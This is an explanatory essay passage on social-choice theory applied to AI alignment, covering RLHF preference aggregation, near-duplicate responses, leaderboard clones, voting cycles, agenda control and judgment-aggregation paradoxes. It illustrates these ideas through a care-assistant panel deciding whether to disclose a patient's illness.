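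Language models write most of the responses that people compare, so a model's tendencies largely determine the options. Developers decide which models to sample, which prompts to use and which responses to filter out. A company that asks the public to rank four responses, as OpenAI has done, also chooses the four responses.

A step that looks like data cleaning can change the voting rule. Halpern and colleagues point out that developers often replace a divided set of answers with the majority's answer before they fit the scores. This turns the Borda count into the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many head-to-head contests they win. In the example, "keep" wins both of its contests, so an engineer who meant only to remove noise would reverse the answer, giving "keep" the highest score even with "family" in the pool.

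Further training can magnify such effects. The developer usually limits how far the model can move from its earlier behaviour. When that limit is loose, a small difference in score can shift a large share of the model's responses from one answer to another.

### Near-duplicates in the training data

Exact copies are easy to merge, but a language model tends to give the same few answers in many different words. A pool of responses may therefore contain thirty paraphrases of "tell the doctor" and two of "keep the secret", and these counts reflect the model's tendencies more than anyone's values.

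Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, adapted Tideman's condition to this situation. They call a method robust to approximate clones if adding a response very similar to an existing one hardly changes any of the scores. They proved that standard RLHF lacks this property and proposed a method that achieves it by giving less weight to responses with close neighbours.

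The weights come from a map of all possible responses, on which similar responses lie close together. Each response's weight is the share of the map that is nearer to it than to any other response in the data. In the researchers' illustration, the map is a square with responses at three of its corners, weighted 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. When they add a fourth response next to one of the corners weighted 0.375, that corner's weight falls to 0.025 and the new response gets about 0.395. Together the two have 0.42, not far from the original 0.375. The other two weights fall only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24.

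Procaccia and colleagues tried both methods on the prompt "Describe Paris". OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The standard method scored descriptions about romance highest on average when trained on the original data, but scored those about art highest when near-duplicates were added. Under the weighted method, each topic's score was roughly the same with and without the near-duplicates.

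The researchers built this test to show that the problem can occur, and they draw no conclusion about how often it does in real training data. Their proof also assumes that people value similar texts similarly. This is plausible for descriptions of Paris but less plausible for moral advice. "Tell his doctor" and "tell his doctor unless he objects" share most of their words and could be placed close together on the map, even though a panel might disagree sharply about them. Whoever chooses the measure of similarity decides which answers count as the same, and so has some of the power that the method was meant to remove.

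Duplicates can also help a company whose AI models are the options. On the website Arena, users compare responses from two anonymous models, and the site ranks the models with the Bradley–Terry method. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, show that a company can gain by entering the same model several times, even if all users share the same preferences. Each copy gets its own random set of votes, so each gives the company another chance to rank first by luck. Luck matters more when models are close in quality, and when the researchers wrote, the top model won only 58% of its comparisons with the model in twentieth place.

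As a remedy, Hays and colleagues propose that each company rank its own models. If the votes contradict that ranking, all the models involved receive the lowest of their scores, so a copy that scores higher by luck gains nothing. This advantage comes from chance, so it shrinks as votes accumulate. More votes would not have helped in the Paris example, where the problem was disagreement among the simulated annotators.

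### Which pairs people compare

Clones can do more than change the order of a few similar answers. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) asked how much worse off people could end up on average. They define a training method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best average satisfaction any permitted model could achieve to the average satisfaction the trained model delivers. A distortion of 2 means people might get only half the average satisfaction that was possible.

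Some loss is unavoidable because a comparison records which response someone prefers but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary chatbot for college applicants. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. If the developer trains the chatbot on users' comparisons, it mentions the grant less often, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who needed the money.

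The choice of comparisons can make the loss much worse. Gölz and colleagues construct a case with three responses, A, B and C. Nearly everyone loves C, likes A a little and gets nothing from B. A tiny minority loves B and gets nothing from the other two. Almost all the comparisons set A or B against C. The majority nearly always picks C, but the minority's votes let B beat C slightly more often than A does, so B scores higher than A. Direct comparisons between A and B would put A well ahead, but the data contain too few of them to change the ranking.

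This can do harm only if the trained model cannot simply give response C, which has the highest score. Suppose the original model almost never produced C, and the developer limits how far training may change its behaviour. The model is then effectively choosing between A and B, and it learns to give B, which almost nobody wants. Gölz and colleagues note that the questioner could get the same result by filling the pool with copies of C and drawing from it evenly, since duplicating an option makes it appear more often.

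The worst case depends on how reliably people pick the response they prefer. If someone would choose their least favourite response over their favourite 1% of the time, the formula of Gölz and colleagues limits the distortion of RLHF to about 5.5, provided that training can change the model freely. If training limits how far the model may drift, that guarantee no longer holds, and the worst case grows exponentially as people's choices become more reliable. If the questioner can also choose which responses to pair, the distortion has no upper limit. These worst cases are mathematical constructions and do not measure how far any existing model falls short.

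An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback does much better by this standard. It skips the scores and looks for a mixture of responses that no other permitted mixture would beat in more than half of comparisons. Its distortion is at most about 2.34 under the same 1% assumption, however often each pair appears in the data. If each person supplies only one comparison, no method can guarantee lower distortion when there are many possible responses. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) extends this kind of guarantee from the average user to separate groups of users.

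All these guarantees compare the trained model with the best it could have done with the responses under consideration. If nobody included "give the man a week to tell his doctor himself" among them, a method could achieve a perfect distortion of 1 and still never offer the answer most people would have chosen.

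## Choosing the order of votes

Even when the list of options is complete, the questioner may decide which two the deciders vote on first and which one the winner then faces. When majorities form a cycle, as they did on the care panel, that choice can determine the result without anyone's preferences changing. By contrast, the order in which people read moral cases can change the answers they give.

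### A panel of three

Suppose three people decide what the care assistant should do about the sick man's secret.

- Ruth prefers keep > doctor > family.
- Tom prefers doctor > family > keep.
- Nadia prefers family > keep > doctor.

Nadia could have a reason for her ranking, even if it looks odd. She may think that the assistant should either keep its promise or turn to people who love the man, and that involving a doctor would break the promise without giving him any company.

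These rankings produce the same cycle as before. Keep beats doctor, doctor beats family, and family beats keep, each by 2 to 1. The table shows the winner for every possible order.

| First vote | Winner then faces | Result of sincere voting | Result of strategic voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep or doctor | Family | Family | Doctor |
| Doctor or family | Keep | Keep | Family |
| Family or keep | Doctor | Doctor | Keep |

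Under sincere voting, each member votes at each step for the option they prefer. In the first row, keep beats doctor and then loses to family. The option introduced last always wins, because the first vote eliminates the only option that could have beaten it. A questioner who wants a particular option to win only has to introduce it last.

Strategic voters look ahead to later votes. In the first row, Ruth can see that if keep survives the first vote, it will lose to family, which she likes least, but if doctor survives, it will beat family. Her first vote is in effect a choice between family and doctor, so she votes for doctor even though keep is her favourite. Tom also votes for doctor, and doctor wins. Ruth's switch changes the result even if the other two vote sincerely.

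The questioner can still choose the winner when voters are strategic, because each of the three options wins under one of the orders. But the option introduced last now always loses. A questioner who wants family and introduces it last, expecting sincere votes, will get doctor if Ruth looks ahead. To get family from strategic voters, the questioner has to introduce keep last.

Ruth can only do this if she knows what the second vote will be and roughly how the others will vote. She may also have to explain her vote. *Equilibrium Agenda Formation* (Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton, 2001) mentions a case from the 1950s that approximately fits the cycle. The US House of Representatives was considering federal funding for local public schools, and a representative named Powell proposed an amendment to deny it to segregated schools. One majority preferred the original bill to no funding, another preferred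 the amended bill to the original, and a third preferred no funding to the amended bill. Supporters of both funding and desegregation could have saved the original bill by voting against the amendment, but that vote would have been hard to explain to their constituents. A care panel whose votes become public could face similar pressure to vote sincerely.

### McKelvey's theorem

Three options allow only a small cycle. In 1976 the political scientist Richard McKelvey showed that when a policy can vary continuously in two or more respects, cycles almost always cover the whole range of possible policies.

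Suppose the panel's disclosure policy now has two numbers: how many secrets in every 100 the assistant tells the doctor, and how many it tells the family. It can tell both the same secret, so the numbers need not add up to 100. The three members now hold fairly similar views. Ruth's ideal is (40, 40), Tom's is (60, 40) and Nadia's is (50, 60). Each prefers policies closer to their ideal, measured in a straight line.

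These ideals can be drawn as three points on a sheet of paper, with the current policy as a fourth. A circle centered on each ideal passes through the current policy. Each member prefers any policy inside their own circle to the current one, so a proposal where two circles overlap wins by 2 to 1. The overlaps extend outward from the current policy, and at least one reaches further from the middle of the group than the current policy does. The questioner proposes a point near the far end of that overlap and wins. The questioner then draws new circles through the new policy and repeats the process. The table gives one such path.

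| Vote | Current policy | Proposal | Members in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (50, 46) | (50, 35) | Ruth, Tom |
| 2 | (50, 35) | (69, 45) | Tom, Nadia |
| 3 | (69, 45) | (27, 66) | Ruth, Nadia |
| 4 | (27, 66) | (27, 15) | Ruth, Tom |
| 5 | (27, 15) | (99, 51) | Tom, Nadia |

The members voted honestly and every proposal won a majority, but after five votes the policy is for the assistant to tell the doctor in 99 cases out of 100. No member wanted more than 60, and all three prefer the policy they started with.

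McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, proved that a path of majority votes almost always exists from any policy to any other when preferences are based on straight-line distance. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, relaxed the distance condition. People's preferences need only vary continuously from one policy to the next, and no two people's preferences may coincide within any small region. A path then connects almost any two policies, even if everybody likes the final policy less than some alternative.

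The exception is a group in which one policy beats or ties every other. With an odd number of members who all have different ideals, this policy must be one member's ideal, and the other members must form pairs on exactly opposite sides of it. A slight change in one member's ideal can destroy this balance. But when the policy is a single number, the median member's ideal beats every alternative, which is why cycles did not arise in the earlier example with one disclosure rate.

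The theorem shows that a path exists, which does not mean that committees will follow one. To use such a path, a questioner must know every member's preferences and be free to make any number of proposals, however far apart. The members must vote sincerely and act on tiny differences. In the fifth vote above, the proposal brings Tom and Nadia less than one point closer to their ideals, which are still 40 and 50 points away. If either of them ignored such small gains, the proposal would fail.

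### How far a questioner can move the result

Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, asked how many votes a path would need. They used the yolk, which is the smallest circle that touches every median line. A median line is any line with no more than half of the members' ideal policies on either side. The yolk's centre marks the middle of the group, and its radius, *r*, measures how far the group is from having a policy that no other can beat.

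For three members, the yolk is the circle that just fits inside the triangle formed by their ideals. On the care panel, its centre is at about (50, 46) and its radius *r* is about 6.2. Feld and colleagues show that a policy always beats any alternative that is more than 2*r* further from the centre. One vote can therefore move the policy outward by at most 2*r*, or about 12.4 points here. Starting from the centre, five votes can move it at most about 62 points away, and the path in the table went 49 points.

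Moving inward is much easier, because a questioner needs at most two votes to get from the default to any policy closer to the centre. Moving outward usually requires large jumps back and forth, like the one from (69, 45) to (27, 66), and these might make a panel suspicious.

Procedural rules can tighten the limit. If the default must enter the voting last, the final policy has to beat it directly, so the result can be at most 2*r* further out than the default, however many votes come before. If the questioner must announce the full agenda in advance and the members vote strategically, the limit is 4*r*, or about 25 points on the care panel. Capping the distance between each proposal and the current policy can also reduce how far a vote moves the policy outward. In an example by Feld and colleagues, the yolk has a radius of 1 and no proposal may be more than 6 from the current policy. When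 the current policy is 2 from the centre, the cap makes no difference and a vote can move the policy outward by 2. When it is 30 from the centre, a vote can move it outward by only 0.2.

They expect the yolk to be small compared with the spread of ideals in most groups, and probably to shrink as new members join. If so, a panel of three is especially vulnerable to the questioner's choice of vote order, and a panel of thirty would be much less so.

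In laboratory experiments, groups also tend to stay near the centre. Palfrey (2014), in *Experiments in Political Economy*, describes 65 five-member committees that Morris Fiorina and Charles Plott studied in the 1970s. Each committee chose a point on a two-dimensional grid, which determined each member's pay. In one set of committees, the researchers had shifted one member's ideal point slightly so that every point would lose a vote to some other point. Outcomes still clustered in much the same way as when an unbeatable point existed. The results show that a cycle does not by itself scatter outcomes. But any member could make a proposal or move to adjourn, so the experiments didn't test what a single questioner in control of the agenda could do.

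A later experiment by Kormendi and Plott gave one of five members the power to block proposals. Theory predicted that outcomes would fall on the line between that member's ideal policy and the policy that would have been unbeatable without the blocking power, and the results fitted this closely. But preferences over outcomes did not fully explain the results in Eavey and Miller's three-person committees, where a fair option won eight times out of ten against the option that majority-rule theory predicted. People deciding value questions may care about fairness at least as much as those committee members did.

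### Rules that stop the cycling

The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle used procedural rules to explain why legislatures don't constantly change their decisions, even if majorities can nearly always overturn them. These rules can keep an outcome in place when preferences alone would not. Palfrey credits Shepsle and Barry Weingast with this concept, called structure-induced equilibrium, and counts Romer and Rosenthal's take-it-or-leave-it budgets as an early example.

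Suppose a rule allows each proposal to change only one of the care policy's two numbers. The members' ideals for telling the doctor are 40, 60 and 50, so the median is 50. Their ideals for telling the family are 40, 40 and 60, so the median is 40. Once the policy reaches (50, 40), no permitted proposal can defeat it. Tom and Nadia would both prefer (55, 45), but they can't propose it because it changes both numbers.

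The result also depends on how someone has divided the policy into issues. The panel could instead vote on the total number of disclosures and on how many more should go to the doctor than to the family. The median total is 100 and the median difference is zero, so the panel would settle at (50, 50). The assistant would tell families in 50 cases instead of 40, although nobody had changed their mind. A rule that prevents endless cycling can therefore still leave power with whoever wrote it.

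### What strategic voters can rule out

Strategic voting protects deciders from some of the worst results. Suppose the original list also includes "tell the family and hide this from the man", which Ruth, Tom and Nadia all rank just below "tell the family". If they vote sincerely, the questioner can get this option chosen by putting it last. Family loses to doctor, doctor loses to keep, and keep loses to the new option. Every member ranks this result below "tell the family", which the panel has already rejected.

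Strategic voters will not choose the new option under any order that includes all four options, because family covers it. One option covers another if it beats the other directly and loses only to options that also beat the other. Nicholas Miller suggested in 1980 that strategic voting would limit an agenda setter in this way. Shepsle and Weingast proved in 1984 that if a questioner fixes the agenda in advance and the deciders vote strategically, the result can't be an option the default covers.

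Jeffrey Banks later identified exactly which options strategic voters can choose when the agenda includes every option. To find one, one starts with any option, adds another that beats it, then adds one that beats both, and continues until no remaining option beats all those added. The last option added belongs to the Banks set. In the original three-way cycle, one can start with keep, add family, and stop there because doctor does not beat keep. Family is therefore in the set, and the same method shows that the other two are as well. The Banks set excludes the deceptive fourth option but doesn't help the panel choose among the first three.

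When the deciders write the agenda themselves, the possible outcomes are again those in the Banks set. Dutta and colleagues found this for a procedure in which any voter can add options, everybody anticipates what others may add, and the group then votes on the options in sequence.

These results concern agendas in which the winner of each vote faces the next option. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* points out that real legislatures and committees often use other kinds of agenda, and that agendas have more influence when these other kinds are allowed, even if everyone votes strategically. The order of votes also causes problems when the propositions are logically linked.

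### A questioner who adapts to each vote

Most of this protection disappears if the questioner can wait for each result before choosing the next proposal. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) studies a questioner who makes a fixed number of proposals, one at a time. Each proposal that passes becomes the new default, and the group adopts the default that stands after the last vote. The questioner can't make binding promises about later proposals, and everyone votes strategically.

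Their main example has four options, which fit the care panel if the fourth is "tell both". The questioner ranks the options both > family > doctor > keep, and the default is to keep the secret. The members' preferences are now as follows.

- Ruth prefers keep > both > family > doctor.
- Tom prefers family > doctor > keep > both.
- Nadia prefers doctor > keep > both > family.

With three votes, the questioner gets "tell both". The members reason backwards from the last vote, when the questioner will propose their own favourite among the options that can beat the current default. The questioner will propose doctor if the default is still keep, family if it is doctor, and both if it is family. By the same reasoning, two votes starting from keep end in family, and two starting from doctor end in both. In the first of three votes, the members therefore choose doctor over keep, because both beats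 family.

The questioner first proposes "doctor". Ruth and Nadia know that rejecting it will eventually lead to "family" and accepting it will lead to "both". They each prefer "both" to "family", so they vote yes. For the same reason, they then vote to replace "doctor" with "family" and "family" with "both".

Every member ranks this result below the default they started with. They might agree to reject every proposal, but Tom and Nadia would break the agreement at the last vote, because they would rather accept doctor than keep the secret. If the questioner had been required to announce all the proposals in advance, the best result the questioner could have achieved was family.

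The result depends on a condition that Ali and colleagues call manipulability. For every policy except the questioner's favourite, there must be another policy that both the questioner and a majority prefer to it. If this holds and there are enough votes, the questioner gets their favourite whatever the initial default is. With a finite list of policies and no ties in anyone's ranking, one vote fewer than the number of policies is always enough. If the condition doesn't hold, there are some initial defaults from which the questioner can't get their favourite.

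Manipulability does not hold when a policy is a single number and the median member disagrees with the questioner. Ali and colleagues show that with two numbers, it does not hold whenever the questioner's ideal is outside the area enclosed by the members' ideals. Strategic members could therefore have prevented the votes from reaching (99, 51). With three or more numbers and preferences based on distance, manipulability almost always holds, even if the members largely agree with one another and the questioner's ideal is far from all of theirs. A questioner with a two-part decision can therefore gain by adding a third part, such as how often the assistant tells a neighbour, even if everyone had considered that part settled.

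The yolk still affects how long this takes. A majority has to prefer each step to the last, so a single step can't move the policy outward by more than 2*r*. With a small yolk, the questioner has to hold more votes, but in three dimensions they can still get there.

The questioner's power also depends on the deadline. Ali and colleagues cite earlier models in which a group can reopen the question indefinitely, and the questioner has much less power. A questioner does best with a moderate number of votes and a firm end point, so they have a reason to invent a deadline if none exists. Software that consults a panel could easily meet these conditions, since it can write each proposal after the previous vote and may have a real deadline if the man's health is getting worse. The model also assumes that members can precisely predict each other's votes and the questioner's future proposals, which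 few panels could do. But the questioner in this example could use the same three proposals to get the same result from members who vote sincerely.

### The flying club

The best-known practical test, described in Michael Levine and Charles Plott's *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), began when a large flying club to which they both belonged had to choose a fleet of aircraft. Preliminary meetings had reduced hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, and members disagreed strongly about those that remained. The club planned to meet once and decide by majority vote.

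Plott (1986), in *Dimensions of Parallelism*, recalls that a club's agenda for choosing its fleet was designed to produce the fleet that one member liked best, and that no other member knew this. The theory behind the agenda was untested and the other members' preferences were largely unknown, but the club chose the intended fleet.

This success could have been luck, so Levine and Plott repeated the decision in a laboratory. They based the participants' preferences on a questionnaire that club members had answered after the meeting, but adjusted them to make the outcome somewhat harder to control through the agenda. The options were letters of the alphabet, so that nobody would bring in opinions about aeroplanes. Each participant earned money depending on the group's choice and knew only their own payments. The agenda had the same mathematical structure as the club's but fewer options. When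 the researchers changed the agenda and kept the preferences the same, the groups' decisions changed.

The experiments are good evidence that an agenda can change what a group decides, but weaker evidence that it changed the club's decision. Plott says the agenda must have influenced the club if its members had preferences close to those in the laboratory and translated them into votes in the same way, but that nobody can be certain of either. The agenda's designer also knew much less about the voters than McKelvey's theorem assumes, which suggests that a questioner may not need complete information to influence a decision.

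Going last is not always an advantage. Fischbacher and Schudy, in *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, studied committees that voted yes or no on a known series of separate proposals. Members traded votes in ways that favoured early proposals, whether or not a chair controlled the order. Chairs used their control to benefit themselves, but members did little to punish them, partly because chairs returned favours more often than other members. A care panel that decides many cases together could develop similar habits, which a model of a single decision would miss.

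### How likely cycles are on value questions

For a short list of options, cycles should be fairly uncommon. If three deciders each chose one of the six possible rankings of three options at random, the chance of a cycle would be 12 in 216, or about 5.6%. For a very large group, the chance approaches 8.8%. But real people's rankings aren't random, and shared ways of thinking can make cycles rarer or more common.

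Cycles can't occur in an odd-sized group if everyone sees the options as points on the same scale and prefers those closer to their own position. Suppose all three members of the original panel thought only about how far the man's secret would spread, from keep through doctor to family. Nobody would then rank doctor last, because it is the middle option. Nadia ranks it last because she also cares about loyalty and company. Value questions often involve several such considerations. Draper and Sorell listed six values for a care robot alone, so people could reasonably rank the same options by different values. Cycles are therefore plausible on such questions, but this doesn't show how often they occur.

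If one option on the agenda beats every other in a direct vote, it wins in any order, under both sincere and strategic voting, so controlling the order gives the questioner no advantage. But a questioner who also writes the options may be able to create a cycle. In the school funding case, a majority preferred the bill to no funding, and the cycle arose only when Powell's amendment added a third option. The frequency of cycles on lists drawn up without such a purpose is therefore a poor guide to how often a determined questioner could create one.

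The voting record may not reveal a cycle either. With three options, two votes produce a winner and leave one pair uncompared. When keep beats doctor and family then beats keep, the minutes show two clear majorities but not that doctor would have beaten family.

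## Splitting one value question into several

Cycles need at least three options, so if the panel only has to choose between telling the doctor and staying silent, the questioner can't exploit the order of options. The questioner can still change the result by asking about the reasons for disclosure instead of disclosure itself.

Suppose Ruth, Tom and Nadia now agree on the rule that the assistant should tell the man's doctor if and only if the danger to him is serious and disclosure would reduce it. They disagree about whether his case meets these conditions.

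| Panel member | Is the danger serious? | Would disclosure reduce it? | Should the assistant disclose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tom | Yes | No | No |
| Nadia | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the panel votes directly on the conclusion, it rejects disclosure 2 to 1. If it votes on the two premises and applies the rule to the results, each premise passes 2 to 1 and the assistant calls the doctor. Every member is consistent, but only Ruth accepts both premises.

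Whether splitting the question favors disclosure depends on the rule. Suppose the assistant should disclose if the man's life is in danger *or* if he could infect other people. Tom accepts only the first reason, Nadia accepts only the second and Ruth accepts neither. If they vote on each reason separately, both fail 2 to 1, but a direct vote on disclosure would pass 2 to 1. A questioner who wants disclosure would therefore split up an "and" rule but put an "or" rule to the panel as a single question.

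### From courts to a general theorem

The problem first came to attention in work on appeal courts. Kornhauser and Sager (1986) objected in *Unpacking the Court* that theories of how judges decide cases ignored that appeal judges decide in groups. Their standard example has the same structure as the care panel's case. A defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it, and three judges split on these issues as Ruth, Tom and Nadia do. Kornhauser and Sager (2004) call this the doctrinal paradox in *The Many as One* and point out that the outcome then depends on which voting method the court chooses.

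With three premises, voting on each one separately can produce a decision that every voter opposes. *Aggregating sets of judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes three employees who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They will do so only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different premise, so all three oppose the sacrifice. Yet each premise passes 2 to 1, so a vote on the premises commits them to the sacrifice.

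List and Pettit proved that no voting method can meet all of the following conditions:

- It works for every combination of individual views, as long as each person has a view on every proposition, is consistent and accepts whatever follows from their own views.
- It gives everyone equal weight.
- It treats all propositions alike, so that the verdict on each depends only on who accepts it, in the same way for all of them.
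- The group's own verdicts are complete and consistent and include whatever follows from them.

The theorem applies whenever two or more people judge two separate claims and the combination of both. The care panel shows why. "The danger is serious", "disclosure would reduce it" and "these are not both true" have two supporters each. A method that gives everyone equal weight and treats propositions alike must therefore accept all three or reject all three. Either result is a contradiction, because the third claim denies that the first two are both true, and rejecting it means accepting them both.

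Every workable method gives something up. Voting only on the premises treats propositions unequally, because the panel never votes on the conclusion. Giving a chair the final say gives up equal weight among members. Requiring a large enough supermajority prevents contradictions but leaves some questions unanswered. With three propositions, the threshold must exceed two thirds, so a panel of three would have to be unanimous. Ruth, Tom and Nadia do not all agree on any proposition in the table, so the man would get the default outcome.

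The problem also disappears if the members can stand in a single line that, for every proposition, has all the supporters on one side and all the opponents on the other. The majority then agrees with the middle member about everything. Ruth, Tom and Nadia cannot be lined up this way.

List and Pettit also stress that no proposition is inherently a premise. A panel member might be more certain that the assistant should keep this man's secret than of any claim about his health, and might reason backwards from that conclusion. A questioner who labels some propositions as premises has already decided which of the panel's views will prevail.

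### When earlier answers bind later ones

Groups often settle connected questions one at a time and treat earlier answers as fixed. List (2004) analyses this procedure in *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions*. At each step, the group adopts the answer its earlier verdicts imply, if there is one, and otherwise follows its majority. The table applies this procedure to three possible orders of the care panel's questions.

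| Order of questions | Decided by majority | Implied by those verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Serious? Helpful? Disclose? | Serious, helpful | Disclose |
| Disclose? Serious? Helpful? | Do not disclose, serious | Not helpful |
| Disclose? Helpful? Serious? | Do not disclose, helpful | Not serious |

Whichever question comes last, the panel decides it against its own majority view. It approves disclosure only if disclosure comes last. The order also affects the recorded reasons. In the bottom row, the panel officially finds that the danger is not serious, although two of its three members think it is. That finding could do harm if the assistant later applies it to other people with the same illness.

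List proved that the order of the questions can reverse a verdict if and only if some of the group's separate views imply a proposition and others imply its opposite. No method that gives everyone equal weight and always reaches a verdict on every question can avoid such conflicts for every combination of individual views.

In a working-paper version, List (2002) gives the example of a government with three members. All three oppose a tax rise, but a different majority supports more spending on each of education, health and defence, and everyone agrees that the country can't afford all three increases without higher taxes. If the government rules out a tax rise first, it has to refuse the last spending increase it considers, but if it approves the spending first, it has to raise taxes against the wishes of every member.

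An AI system that stores panel decisions as rules could produce the same effect without anyone planning it. Suppose one panel finds in January that this illness is a serious danger, and another finds in February that telling a doctor usually reduces the danger. In March, the assistant can deduce, without asking anyone, that it should disclose the illness. Its records would show a majority for each finding, but no panel would have voted on disclosure.

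Making earlier answers binding also gives deciders a reason to vote dishonestly. Tom believes the danger is serious but thinks disclosure would do no good. If the panel votes on the premises first, he can vote "no" on whether the danger is serious, defeat that premise 2 to 1 and prevent the disclosure. List shows that under methods like majority voting, no single member can gain by voting dishonestly when the order of the questions makes no difference to the result.

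A single person's conclusions can be path-dependent too. List imagines someone who is inclined to believe that school leavers should be free to plan their own lives, that this freedom rules out compulsory national service, that national service reduces crime, and that reducing crime would justify it. That person will oppose national service if the argument starts from freedom but support it if the argument starts from crime. In *Framing as Path Dependence*, Gold and List (2004) use the same model to explain framing effects in individual choices.

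### Redescribing the same issue

*Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation* (Dietrich, 2016) starts with the chair of a central bank's board who wants the board to conclude that prices will rise. A majority believes they won't. The chair therefore takes that question off the agenda and has the board vote separately on whether the economy will grow and whether growth would bring inflation. A different majority says yes to each, and together the two answers imply that prices will rise.

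Dietrich treats two lists of questions as equivalent if complete answers to either list settle exactly the same further claims. By this test, the split care question is not equivalent to the original. Answers about danger and benefit settle whether to disclose, but a "no" to disclosure leaves open whether the danger is serious. The split ballot therefore collects more information, and it also gives a different result.

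Redescription in the strict sense can also change the result. Cariani, Pauly and Snyder (2008), in *Decision framing in judgment aggregation*, adapt a 1991 debate about whether Germany's parliament and government should move from Bonn to Berlin. On their imaginary committee, one member wants to move both, another only the parliament and the third only the government. The committee can be asked where the parliament should be, where the government should be, and whether they should share a city. Each institution must be in one of the two cities, so the answers to any two of these questions determine the third.

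| Questions put to the committee | Majority answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Move the parliament? Move the government? | Yes, yes | Both move |
| Move the parliament? Keep them in the same city? | Yes, no | Only the parliament moves |
| Move the government? Keep them in the same city? | Yes, no | Only the government moves |

The three pairs are logically equivalent, yet each produces a different member's preferred outcome. A direct vote on moving both fails 2 to 1 however the question is described. But the committee would also vote down moving only the parliament, moving only the government and moving neither, so direct votes would leave it without a decision.

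Cariani and colleagues asked which methods always give the same answer when someone redescribes the issue. They found that, with enough separate propositions (three for a panel of three), such a method must treat each person's full set of views as a package. It can consider only which people hold identical packages, and it must adopt one of those packages whole. One such method chooses the most common package. When every package is different, however, someone needs a casting vote, so the members no longer have equal weight. If the group may remain undecided, the method can treat everyone equally, but on the Bonn question it then returns all three positions without choosing among them.

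Adding a question can also change the result when a panel votes on packages. Suppose four members of a panel of seven accept both premises for disclosure and three reject both. The questioner then also asks whether the assistant should warn the man before calling his doctor. The four split two and two, and the other three all say no. The package chosen by those three is now the most common, so the assistant stays silent, although four of the seven still support disclosure. The same vote-splitting occurs under plurality voting when someone divides one option into two.

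Dietrich considers changes to the list of questions as well as redescriptions, and the results are even less encouraging. Suppose a method must reach complete and consistent verdicts for any combination of consistent individual views, and no change to the list may reverse any verdict, including one the panel's answers only imply. Then, on any list with more than one issue, the method must either let one fixed person decide or give the same answer whatever people think.

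Protecting only the verdicts on questions actually asked is easier. The care panel could accept a claim only if everyone accepts it and otherwise treat it as false. It would then reject both premises and disclosure, whichever of them were on the ballot. But rejecting both premises would contradict Ruth, Tom and Nadia, who all think at least one is true. Dietrich proved that, for almost all lists, only rule by one person can both protect the answers to questions asked and ensure that no change of list reverses a verdict everyone supports. An exception is a list of thresholds, such as whether the risk of death is above 1%, above 5% or above 10%. Majority voting is safe there because it follows the member with the middle estimate.

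### Voting on reasons or on results

Since no method is immune, the choice between voting on premises and voting on conclusions needs its own justification. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues for voting on premises. As Kornhauser and Sager summarize his view, a group may impose a burden on its members only if it has democratically accepted principles that require the burden and the members had a proper chance to contest those principles. If the group votes only on whether to call the sick man's doctor, he has no finding to dispute, such as that he is in serious danger.

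Public reasons also help with later cases. If the care panel votes directly on disclosure and rejects it, it can't give an explanation that most of its members accept, because most think the danger is serious and most think disclosure would help. The assistant would then have no guidance for the next patient, whose illness is a little worse.

Kornhauser and Sager reply that a group should not always vote on reasons first. They describe three friends choosing between a bistro and a rib restaurant. Patricia and Lisa both care about quality, but Patricia thinks the bistro is better and Lisa thinks the rib restaurant is. Jane agrees with Lisa about the food but prefers the bistro because it is close. If the friends voted first on whether quality should decide and then on which restaurant was better, they would eat ribs, although two of the three want to go to the bistro. Overruling Jane because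 her reason is convenience would be absurd.

Kornhauser and Sager attribute the difference to what people are voting on. Individuals have the final say over their own preferences, but a judgment can be wrong by a standard independent of the person who makes it. The argument for voting on premises is therefore weaker when panel members are choosing a policy for assistants in their own homes than when they are judging whether a stranger is in danger.

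Voting on premises also assumes that everyone accepts the rule connecting them to the conclusion. Suppose a fourth member believes the assistant should never break a promise to an adult of sound mind. That member could honestly answer "yes" to both premises and still oppose disclosure, but those answers would count as votes for disclosure. The questioner would have settled the moral question by choosing the rule, and asked the panel only about the facts. A direct vote avoids this and lets people agree on an act for different reasons, as Tom and Nadia do when they oppose disclosure.

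### Which method finds the right answer

Where the premises are matters of fact, one can ask which method is right more often. Luc Bovens, Wlodek Rabinowicz and List have all studied this using Condorcet's jury theorem, which states that if voters judge independently and are each more likely to be right than wrong, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. Suppose each of three members has a 70% chance of judging each premise correctly, and all errors are independent. The chances of a correct decision are then as follows:

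| True premises | Correct decision | Vote on premises | Direct vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Disclose | 61% | 49% |
| Only one | Stay silent | 83% | 89% |
| Neither | Stay silent | 95% | 98% |

Voting on premises is more accurate than a direct vote when disclosure is right, and less accurate when disclosure is wrong. If all four combinations of true and false premises are equally likely, both methods reach the correct answer about 81% of the time. The choice between them then depends on whether it is worse to betray a confidence needlessly or to leave a sick man without help.

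The advantage of voting on each premise separately is much clearer in larger panels. Suppose both premises are true, so disclosure is right, and each of 101 members has a 60% chance of judging each premise correctly. Separate majority votes will get both premises right about 96% of the time. But each member has only a 36% chance of accepting both premises, so a direct vote will almost never approve disclosure.

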